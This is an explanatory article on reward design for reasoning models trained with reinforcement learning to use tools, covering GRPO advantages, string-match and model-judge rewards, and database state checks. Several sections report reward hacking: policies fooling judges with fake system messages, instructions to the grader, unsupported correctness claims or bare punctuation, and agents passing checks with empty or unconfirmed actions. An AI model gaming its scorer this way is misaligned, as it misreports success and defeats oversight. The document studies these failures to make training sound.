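# Reward design for reasoning models trained to use tools

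## How a reward trains a model that calls tools

Reward design for tool-using models means choosing how to score a language model while it learns to search the web, run code or call other software. The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In the purest form, nobody shows the model when to search or what to type into the search box. It learns to use tools from the score, so a small change in the scoring rule can change how often it searches and how often its answers are right.

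*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-integrated reasoning as bringing external tools into a model's reasoning to solve a user's task. The paper represents it as a sequence of steps, each with some reasoning, one or more tool calls, and the result that comes back. The field borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next output given the transcript so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A turn is one model output within a rollout, and it usually ends in a tool call or an answer.

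### One rollout, from question to score

In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The model is prompted to reason first, put any search query between search tags, and put its final answer between answer tags. Given the question "What is the birth year of the author of Frankenstein?", it writes a sentence of reasoning and then a query, perhaps "Frankenstein author born". The closing search tag halts generation, and a program sends the query to the search engine and adds the top three passages to the transcript. The model continues from this transcript, which now contains the fact that Mary Shelley was born in 1797. It can search again or finish by writing "1797" between answer tags. If a turn contains neither a proper query nor an answer, the program inserts a message that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again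 unless it has reached a fixed limit on actions.

A scoring program then compares "1797" with the reference answer and returns 1. It would return 0 for "1818", the year the novel came out. This scoring rule is called exact match. The score is an outcome reward because it arrives once, at the end.

A code interpreter fits into the same loop. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) halt generation when the model closes a block of code, run the code in an isolated sandbox and insert the output. If the code crashes, they insert the last line of the error message, hypothesizing that this helps the model write better code on its next try. Tool calls slow training considerably. An average training step took 118 seconds without calls, 237 with at most one call per rollout and 288 with at most two.

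The finished transcript mixes text that the policy wrote with text that a tool returned, and training has to treat the two differently. An update changes the probability of tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes. Raising the probability of a retrieved Wikipedia passage would train the model to recite search results. Jin and colleagues therefore mask retrieved tokens, leaving them out of the loss, which is the quantity that the update minimises. The model still reads the passages and conditions its next turn on them, but it isn't trained to reproduce them. With this mask, a seven-billion-parameter base model (Qwen2.5-7B) reached an average exact match of 0.431 over seven question-answering datasets, compared with 0.343 without it. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also masks retrieved documents, and Li and colleagues mask the interpreter's output, which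 they say made training much more stable.

The score of 1 for "1797" is a proxy. The designer wants a model that searches when it lacks a fact, reads the results and answers from them, but the scoring program only compares the model's answer string with the reference answer. A model that guessed the year would also earn a 1, as would one that already knew it and ran a pointless search first.

An experiment on image tools shows how wide this gap can be. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can crop and enlarge part of a picture before answering a question about it. For each crop, they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer if it answered at once, after it saw the real crop, and after it saw random patches of the same size. A call counted as needed if the real crop led to a higher probability than answering at once, and as used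 if it led to a higher probability than the random patches. At the checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, only 10% to 12% of calls were both needed and used, and about two thirds of the credit from an outcome reward went to calls that were neither. The test relies on the model's own probabilities, and the exact shares may not carry over to other tools such as web search, but the cause does, because an outcome reward is given for a whole rollout and every call in it shares the credit. If training pushes hard enough on a proxy, the policy can also drift into shortcuts that earn the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

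### From a score to an update

A reward of 1 for a right answer should change the policy a lot on a question it nearly always gets wrong, and hardly at all on one it nearly always gets right. Reinforcement learning methods therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout scored than its comparison group. The advantage sets the direction and size of the update.

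Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, draws the comparison group from the policy itself. The policy attempts the same task G times and the scorer returns rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With an outcome reward, every token that the policy wrote in rollout i gets the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far one step can move the policy, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but neither changes the advantage.

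Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes the correct rollout up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. Li and colleagues use rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which has the same effect under GRPO. Rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1 also give 1.73 and −0.58, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale factor they share.

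These figures use the standard deviation with the group size in the denominator, as Qian and colleagues do. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the group size minus one, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the same rewards. Group size has a larger effect, and a lone success among sixteen rollouts gets an advantage of 3.87. With three successes out of four, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, because the less common outcome always gets the advantage of larger magnitude. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If p is the share of correct rollouts, the division multiplies each advantage by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at an even split and 4.1 when one rollout in sixteen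 succeeds.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO is based on, trains a second model instead of using a group of rollouts. This model is typically about as large as the policy, and it estimates at each token how much reward the rollout will still earn. The advantage depends on how the actual reward compares with that estimate, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages.

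Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with both PPO and GRPO. GRPO learned faster, which they attribute to the time PPO's value model needs to warm up, but its reward collapsed after many steps while PPO stayed stable. PPO's final accuracy was clearly higher on the 7B base model (0.431 against 0.350), but GRPO's was about 0.01 higher on the three other models they tried.

### Groups without variance, and the weight of small terms

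If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementation and sets the advantage to zero, while Qian and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator, which has the same result, so the group produces no update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks zero-variance prompts. Their rollouts still use compute to run searches and code, but the policy learns nothing from them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

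Suppose the designer adds a second, smaller reward, so that the scorer gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct format. All four answers are wrong, but one rollout is formatted correctly. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. The well-formatted rollout gets 0.075 / 0.0433 = 1.73, the same as a correct answer got in the earlier example. A format bonus of 0.01 or 10 would also have given 1.73.

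| Group of four rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One answer right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, one in correct format | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One right and one wrong in correct format, two wrong without it | 1.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.43, −0.65, −0.65 |
| All right, one with an extra call that costs 0.05 | 1, 1, 1, 0.95 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

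The gap between wrong rollouts that earn the format bonus and those that don't is only 0.22 when one of the answers is right, but 2.31 when all the answers are wrong.

The reverse happens with cost penalties. In the last row, every answer is right, but one rollout made an extra call with a penalty of 0.05. Its advantage is −1.73, the same as for a wrong answer among three right ones, so the update pushes down a correct solution as if it were wrong. Peng and colleagues prove that when all rollouts in a group are correct and differ only in how many penalised calls they made, the GRPO advantage depends on the number of calls, not on the penalty per call. Halving the penalty therefore doesn't weaken the update in these groups. Their own method normalises the outcome but only centres the penalty, so one extra penalised call lowers the advantage by exactly the penalty for that call.

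A term's weight in a reward formula is a poor guide to how much it influences training. A term with a weight of 0.1 has little influence in groups that mix right and wrong answers, but it supplies the whole signal when the answers are all right or all wrong. The proportion of these groups changes as the policy improves. Early in training on a hard task, most groups are all wrong, and a format bonus can supply nearly the whole signal. Late in training on an easy task, most groups are all right, and the signal comes from any penalty on calls or length.

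Magnifying small reward differences can be useful. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) relies on this, adding a reward for diverse answers partly so that a group with uniform accuracy still has some variance to learn from. A format bonus can do the same for a model that cannot yet produce a working search call. Magnification causes problems when the small reward term is noisy or conflicts with the task. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results where rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong scoring. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation lists, where the reward for an item was the share of up to 40 people who had named it. After normalisation, an item named by one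 person could earn the same advantage as an item named by everyone. One training run diverged under this scheme, but a run on another model, with a control on list length added, went well, and the paper treats the magnification as a worst case.

Experiments disagree on whether dividing by the group's standard deviation helps. *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that it sped up learning on mazes. On Countdown, a number puzzle, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that it cut the average accuracy of a 1.5B model from 0.85 to 0.60, though a 3B model did about equally well either way (0.84 without, 0.86 with). *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants on school mathematics at 1B parameters and found a spread of 0.04 between them, while two runs of the same variant could differ by 0.018. None of these experiments trained a model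 to call tools. The magnification of a small reward term follows from the arithmetic, but how much it harms tool training is an open question and depends on what the term rewards. PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation, so a finding about a small reward term under one of the two methods may not hold under the other.

### What is scored, and which tokens receive the credit

When a model is trained to use tools, an outcome reward scores the final answer or the state in which the agent left its environment. An intermediate reward scores a step along the way, such as one search or one function call. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tested an intermediate reward that gave a rollout with a wrong answer but correct format an extra 0.1 if the passages it had retrieved contained the reference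 answer. This was meant to reward a good search even when the model then misread the result.

Designers must also choose which tokens receive that 0.1, and papers do not always state the choice. If the scorer adds it to the rollout's total and GRPO spreads the total over every token, a bonus meant for an intermediate step raises the probability of both the good query and the misreading that followed. An outcome reward spread the same way has the opposite fault, since a useless second search in a correct rollout gets the same 1.73 as the search that found the answer.

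Training can also assign credit to individual steps. DeepSeekMath did this for reasoning without tools. A separate model scores each step, GRPO normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If a rollout's three steps have normalised scores of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, tokens in the first step receive 1, those in the second receive 0 and those in the third receive 0.5. Turn-level advantages apply the same idea to agents, with turns in place of reasoning steps.

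Labels in the literature do not always match these distinctions. Song and colleagues call their method outcome-based, yet in its first stage they give a reward of 0.5 for making at least one search, whether or not the answer is right.

### Where the recipe came from

Most of this work builds on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which DeepSeek trained a base model on mathematics, code and logic using GRPO, with sixteen rollouts per question and no prior training on worked examples. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally and computed by fixed rules. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a news report in Scientific American, quotes an outside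 researcher who thought R1 might have influenced almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 up to that point. R1 used no tools, but from March 2025 other groups let models call tools during rollouts and kept the rule-based scoring, though not always GRPO. R1-Searcher used a modified form of Reinforce++, which like GRPO needs no value model, and after its first stage rewarded word overlap with the reference answer. Search-R1 used PPO by default and rewarded only exact matches, without a format score, because the trained model already followed the format. ToRL used GRPO to train models with a code interpreter. In April, *ReTool* (2025) also trained with a code interpreter, but used a modified PPO and rewarded only correct answers, partly to reduce reward hacking.

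## Rewarding the final answer: exact match, word overlap and model judges

Rewarding correct final answers requires a rule for deciding whether the model's answer matches the reference. Search-R1 and R1-Searcher used string comparisons, and other groups have used a second language model as the judge. Each method produces different kinds of errors, and training moves the policy towards whatever answers the method accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

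### Four ways to compare an answer with its reference

String comparisons usually start by converting both texts to lower case and removing punctuation. Exact match, the rule that Search-R1 uses, then requires the two to be identical. Cover match gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. Word-level F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

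F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and returns a verdict. The table shows the results of all four measures on a question whose reference answer is "Barack Obama".

| Answer | Exact match | Cover match | F1 | A judge that makes no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
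| Barack Obama | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| President Barack Obama | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Barack Obama or Joe Biden | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 or partial credit, depending on its instructions |
| Michelle Obama | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reference answer is "Barack Obama", exact match gives zero to both "President Barack Obama" and "Michelle Obama". This trains the policy to answer in the bare form that the reference uses, but gives it no reward for finding the right person if it adds a title.

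Under cover match, extra words never lower the score and an extra name might raise it, so a policy that is uncertain of the answer scores best by listing every candidate it can generate.

F1 penalizes extra words. A twenty-word answer that contains both words of the reference scores only 0.18. But F1 also rewards overlap in wrong answers. If the wrong answer "Michelle Obama" shares a word with the reference and the other three answers in its group share none, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get. F1 can also reward hedging. If the policy considers only Obama and Biden, with equal probability, naming one of them scores 0.5 on average, while "Barack Obama or Joe Biden" scores 0.57 whichever is right. Naming one person has a higher expected score only when the policy gives that person a probability above 57%.

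### The argument for rewarding only the answer

The case for answer-only rewards rests on three assumptions: a program can check whether an answer is right, good tool use makes right answers more likely, and a policy that samples enough rollouts will use its tools well in some of them. If all three hold, raising the probability of rollouts with right answers also raises the probability of good tool use, and the designer never has to specify what good tool use looks like.

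Short factual answers are the easiest to check, but checkers still make mistakes on them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic scoring. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of them. The reference answer can also be flawed. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, used a language model to screen their question-answer pairs for quality, and it rejected 62% of their original training questions. One rejected question asks where in Thailand a crew filmed *The Beach*. The reference names a single island, but the crew also filmed in Bangkok and Phuket, so an agent that found either of those would have earned no reward.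 Questions with many good answers of varying quality are even harder to check, and Wan and colleagues say they left these out of their experiments. When the task is to change something, such as a booking, a program can check the resulting state instead of the answer's wording.

Rewarding the final answer encourages tool use only where it makes right answers more likely. Suppose a policy searches in half of its rollouts and gets 70% of answers right when it searches and 50% when it answers from memory. In a large group, the rollouts with a search get an average advantage of +0.20 and the others −0.20, so training favours searching. If memory is also right 70% of the time, the average advantage of searching is zero. If irrelevant passages make the policy less accurate, training discourages search. Searching only where it improves answers is reasonable on questions the model already knows, but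 rewarding only that is a poor way to teach a skill it will need on others. Song and colleagues saw this problem with a Llama model. When they skipped their first training stage, which rewards making a search, the model stopped retrieving and answered directly.

Designers can choose training questions that make a model's memory less useful. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud's post-training team, 2026) builds questions around obscure entities with few links in knowledge graphs drawn from Wikipedia, and keeps only the questions that a model cannot easily answer from memory.

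Lucky guesses earn full reward too, and some are hard to recognise. In an example from *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to call tools by writing Python code, an agent was asked when a "Regression" label was added to an issue in a software project. Its last search returned the date the issue was closed, and it submitted that date. The paper presents the run as a success, although the evidence concerned a different event. Luck that varies between rollouts averages out over training, because a policy that reads the right evidence will be right more often than one that guesses, but when a question happens to make a particular mistake produce the right answer, every rollout that makes that mistake is rewarded.

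The sampling premise fails on questions that are too hard for the policy. If the policy answers a question correctly 2.5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has only an 18% chance of containing at least one success. At a 10% success rate, the chance is 57%. Wan and colleagues found that a considerable share of their questions produced groups that were all correct or all wrong, so they drew 256 rollouts for each question and kept those in a middle range of difficulty (2.5% to 10% correct for the harder source, 2.5% to 50% for the easier one). Zhang and colleagues kept questions that the starting model answered correctly in 20% to 80% of ten attempts. Without this filter, training lowered a 7B model's accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks involving files and web pages, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the filter, accuracy rose to 16.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 165 questions,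 so the loss would be two questions and the gain ten. The experiment is small, but it agrees with the arithmetic that the premise holds mainly for questions filtered by difficulty.

Where the premises hold well enough, rewarding outcomes can teach more than imitation does. Song and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning with supervised training on 4,768 rollouts that had reached good answers. Averaged over three datasets, the reinforcement-trained Qwen model scored 60.6 on cover match and the supervised one 50.1. In one example from the paper, the models were asked when the last king of Britain's House of Hanover died. The supervised model assumed from memory that this was George III and searched only for the date of his death, while the reinforcement-trained model first searched for who the last king was. However, the latter's training began with the stage that rewards searching,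 so the comparison supports reinforcement learning in general more than rewarding the answer alone.

### Three string-based rewards on the same model

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base three times, each time with a different answer reward. The table shows the percentage of test answers that contained the reference answer.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
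|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

The paper reports that F1 improved on exact match by up to 52.6% in relative terms, a difference of 20.9 percentage points. F1 also produced the longest responses during training and exact match the shortest, although the paper shows the lengths only as curves. Under cover match, the model often wrote long responses that contained the right answer among irrelevant information, as expected from how that measure is calculated.

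The run trained with exact match got most of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions wrong, which suggests that something in its searching or reasoning failed. Song and colleagues suggest instead that exact match did badly because it is too strict for open-ended questions, but the scores fit that explanation poorly. On HotpotQA, the run came within four points of the other two. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 29.0 on exact match, 29.0 on cover match and 30.0 on F1, so nearly every answer was either exactly right or shared no word with the reference. If the model had been finding the right answers but phrasing them badly, it would have scored much higher on cover match and F1, which are more lenient.

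The three rewards also differed in scale. Exact match and cover match gave +1 or −1, a range of 2, while F1 gave between 0 and 1. All three runs used the same penalty of −2 for bad format, so format counted for twice as much relative to the answer under F1. This difference cannot explain why cover match did so much better than exact match, since those two shared a scale, but it makes cover match and F1 harder to compare. Their average scores differ by only 1.1 points, and cover match was ahead on Bamboogle.

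Search-R1 is further evidence that a model can learn to search well with exact match as its only reward. Wan and colleagues compared its released 7B model with that of R1-Searcher, which was trained on F1, using live web access and a judge to mark the answers. Search-R1 averaged 50.9 and R1-Searcher 40.8. The two systems also differ in data and algorithm, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of F1.

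In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train search agents against a language model that imitates a search engine, which removes the cost of real searches. They report that in preliminary experiments with exact match as the reward, the policy wrote excessively long answers, which made them more likely to include the right one, so they switched to F1. Strict exact match cannot have this effect, because adding a single word to a correct answer lowers its score from 1 to 0. The paper defines exact match strictly for its tests but gives a reward formula only for F1. Cover match does encourage long answers, and Song and colleagues saw them when they used it, so the preliminary runs probably used a looser check under the name of exact match. Because it is not certain which measure they used, the report is weak evidence against exact match as usually defined.

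### Language models as judges

Word overlap can give credit to wrong answers and reject correct ones that are phrased differently. Wan and colleagues compared F1, a measure of word overlap, with a judge on 1,176 answers and collected the disagreements. A birthday of June 16, 1909 scored 0.67 against a reference of June 16, 1911, while "Trojans" scored zero against "the Trojan side" and "Second" scored zero against "2". "56,000" also scored zero against "56000", a result that depends on how the program normalises text. Deleting the comma makes the two identical, but replacing it with a space leaves two fragments, neither of which matches the reference. Such details can have a large effect. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

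A model judge can recognise all of these as right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues use a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to train policies of 7B and 14B parameters. They prompt it to consider accuracy, completeness, relevance and precision, and to grade each answer "Correct" (a reward of 1), "Partially Correct" (0.5) or "Wrong" (0). Code that parses and runs earns up to 0.6 more. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 10.3% to 19.4% for the 7B model and from 15.2% to 26.7% for the 14B model. The paper's ablation varies the data filter, the code rewards and the reuse of old rollouts but not the judge, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed. The middle grade can also encourage hedging. If the judge grades "Barack Obama or Joe Biden" as partially correct, naming both earns a higher expected reward than naming one whenever the policy is less than 50% sure of its best candidate.

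Wan and colleagues directly compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and read pages: F1 and a right-or-wrong verdict from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Averaged over three runs for each reward, the judge-trained agents did substantially better on a test set drawn from ten benchmarks. The researchers plot this gain but don't give its size. Their headline improvement, from 61.4 to 71.1, came from combining the judge with a different training algorithm, better data and a more forgiving treatment of errors at test time.

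The obvious weakness of this comparison is that Gemini-2.5-Flash, which marked the test answers, is a larger model from the same family as the training judge. The two judges agreed on 97.6% of the answers, so only one group of agents had trained on something very close to the test measure. However, Wan and colleagues checked 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, and they got similar results when OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano gave the training rewards. This evidence makes it likely that training with the judge improved the agents' answers rather than only teaching them to suit the test judge, at least for questions with short, definite answers.

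A reward can also combine rules with a judge. *SearchArt* first applies deterministic checks, such as exact match, numerical consistency or equality of sets. A match earns 1. If the rules are inconclusive, a judge gives a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's formula, the rules can confirm an answer but never reject one, so every unmatched answer goes to the judge. The scheme saves judge calls on easy cases and lets right answers in unexpected wording earn credit. It doesn't protect against a judge that accepts wrong answers, because wrong answers rarely pass the rules and so nearly always reach the judge. SearchArt's benchmark results reflect its data and supervised training as well as this reward. Gupta and Joshi report modest gains from similar schemes in mathematics. In one study, consulting a small model whenever the rules rejected an answer added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy. In another,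 a rules-then-model scheme added 2.3 points but increased training time by 26%.

### Random errors and errors the policy can trigger

Rules that compare answers err mostly by failing to reward right answers (false negatives), while judges that write out a verdict err more often by rewarding wrong ones (false positives). Gupta and Joshi report that on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

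If such errors fall at random, they weaken the signal without changing its direction. A wrong answer would earn that judge's false-positive rate on average, 0.336, and a right answer would earn 1 − 0.162 = 0.838. The gap between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 0.502,

about half of what a perfect scorer would give. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the gap matters. While J is positive, right answers still come out ahead and the policy still improves, usually more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left Qwen2.5-7B at 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for training without errors. This tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although J was still 0.4.

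An error that the policy can trigger is much more damaging, even if it is rare at first. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the judge accepts one by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the mistake was random, the next one will reward a different sort of wrong answer, and over many updates no single behaviour is reinforced. If the judge made the mistake because the answer contained a certain phrase, it will reward later answers with that phrase too. Each update then makes the phrase more common, and the policy can produce it far more easily than it can solve the problem.

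In one controlled test in the survey, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any response that contained a particular word. The policy trained with it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When another trigger worked only half of the time, the policy did not learn to use it. In training against a real judge, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase with no solution after it. Against another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Policies also learn to avoid false negatives that follow a pattern. One switched to Chinese when its checker rejected answers in English.

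Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of scoring errors in agents that act over many steps. Search agents should also be vulnerable, because the mechanism requires only a judge that reads text written by the policy, but it is unknown how quickly they would learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. High agreement between two judges doesn't show this either, because it is measured on answers the policy gave before training could reward it for exploiting a judge's mistakes.

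### Which weaknesses training finds

A policy can exploit only the judge weaknesses that its own outputs happen to trigger, and a judge may have many others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose that a policy first exploits the weakness with the highest exposure. They define exposure as how often the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A pattern that makes up 2% of outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about three undeserved rewards in a training step of 256 rollouts.

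They tested this on a 1.5B Qwen model that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers, without tools, and with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Their fourteen patterns included answers containing only punctuation, gibberish, fake system messages, instructions to the grader, and claims to be correct without any working. The untrained model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers first taught it to produce them in a short round of supervised training. Models prepared this way learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 21 runs with hard problems. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6.

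In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns at a time. They chose three pairs in which the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors, and ran each pair twice. The pattern with higher exposure won in all six runs.

| Judge | Exploited first (share the judge accepts) | Competing pattern (share the judge accepts) | More common in the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
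| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Claim of authority that the answer is correct (61%) | Explanation that asserts a proof without giving one (90%) | Claim of authority |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Nothing but punctuation (69%) | Opening words of a solution with nothing after them (86%) | Punctuation |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Explanation that asserts a proof without giving one (90%) | Fake system message (30%) | Fake system message |

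A model can change tricks during training. In both runs that produced bare punctuation, the model had switched to the empty solution openings by the end. Once most responses in a group earn the reward through one trick, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above the group's mean.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's normal answers, but policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was right on 93.3% and was exploited in one run. Another judge, xVerify, accepted none of the fourteen patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Adding a rule to block the pattern a policy had exploited helped little. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues tried this, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later,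 through a different pattern.

All of the exploitation happened on hard problems. Few honest answers succeed there, so an undeserved reward stands out from its group and gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. Filters that keep hard questions so the policy has something to learn therefore also increase the advantage it gets from fooling the judge. The experiment covers one small policy with weaknesses planted in advance, so it can't show how often an ordinary search agent would start exploiting its judge. It does give a practical test to run before training, which is to sample the starting policy and check which of its bad answers the judge accepts.

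Judges also need checking during training, because the policy's outputs change. *SearchArt* uses a separate auditing model that searches rollouts for unreliable verdicts and adds each new trick it finds to its written instructions. An update takes effect only if the updated auditor catches at least 95% of known tricks in a test set and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of honest rollouts.

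## Checking what the agent changed in its environment

A state check scores a rollout with a program that compares the environment afterward with what the task required. When a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking, for example, the program checks the booking database. It doesn't rely on the agent's last message, because the agent can write "I've changed your flight" whether or not it changed anything. There is also no reference answer to compare that message with, and a truthful report could be worded in many other ways.

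### From a starting database to a reward

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, applied this idea to customer service in a form that later systems adapt. Their benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, follows a document of company rules and calls functions that read or write a database. Scoring a rollout takes four steps:

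1. The program loads the task's starting database.
2. The agent and the customer talk until the customer ends the conversation. Each successful write call changes the database.
3. The program compares the final database with the required one, which the task's author defined by listing the correct write calls.
4. The program searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, such as a price.

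The reward is the product

r = r_action × r_output,

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the required one, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain all the required information. Each is otherwise 0, so one failure sets the whole reward to 0.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she asks for whichever saves her more and wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The required database therefore contains one new return request, for the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card. The agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

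| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order, then the prices, quotes both amounts and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks up the prices first, reads the order twice, quotes both amounts and returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quotes both amounts and returns the bottle, but also changes her stored address | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
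| Quotes both amounts and returns the bottle without asking her to confirm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last rollout breaks the shop's rule that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before a return. The database ends up the same whether or not the agent gets it, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. The check on messages is a form of cover match, so an agent that can't work out the saving could pass by listing several figures.

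### The case for ignoring the path

The first two rollouts in the table made different calls, and both served the customer. If a task needs three lookups that don't depend on each other, an agent can make them in six orders. A reward that required one recorded order would reject the other five. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) score the final state because several series of calls can meet the same goal, and a recorded series captures only one of them. A state check also lets an agent recover from a failed call without penalty. The stock phrases that fool model judges have no effect on the database comparison, because it doesn't use any of the policy's text.

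All this holds only if the task requires the agent to change the database. The agent should change nothing when a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, or when company rules require it to refuse a request. On such tasks, any rollout that writes nothing passes the database comparison, even if the agent did nothing at all. The check on messages closes this gap only where the task's author listed required information. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites an earlier audit which found that τ-bench counts empty responses as successes on some tasks.

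One remedy is to bring the calls back into the score. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, train agents in 85 automatically built environments with the reward

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length.

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, R_state measures whether the final databases are equivalent, and P_length penalises needlessly long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set the balance between these terms.

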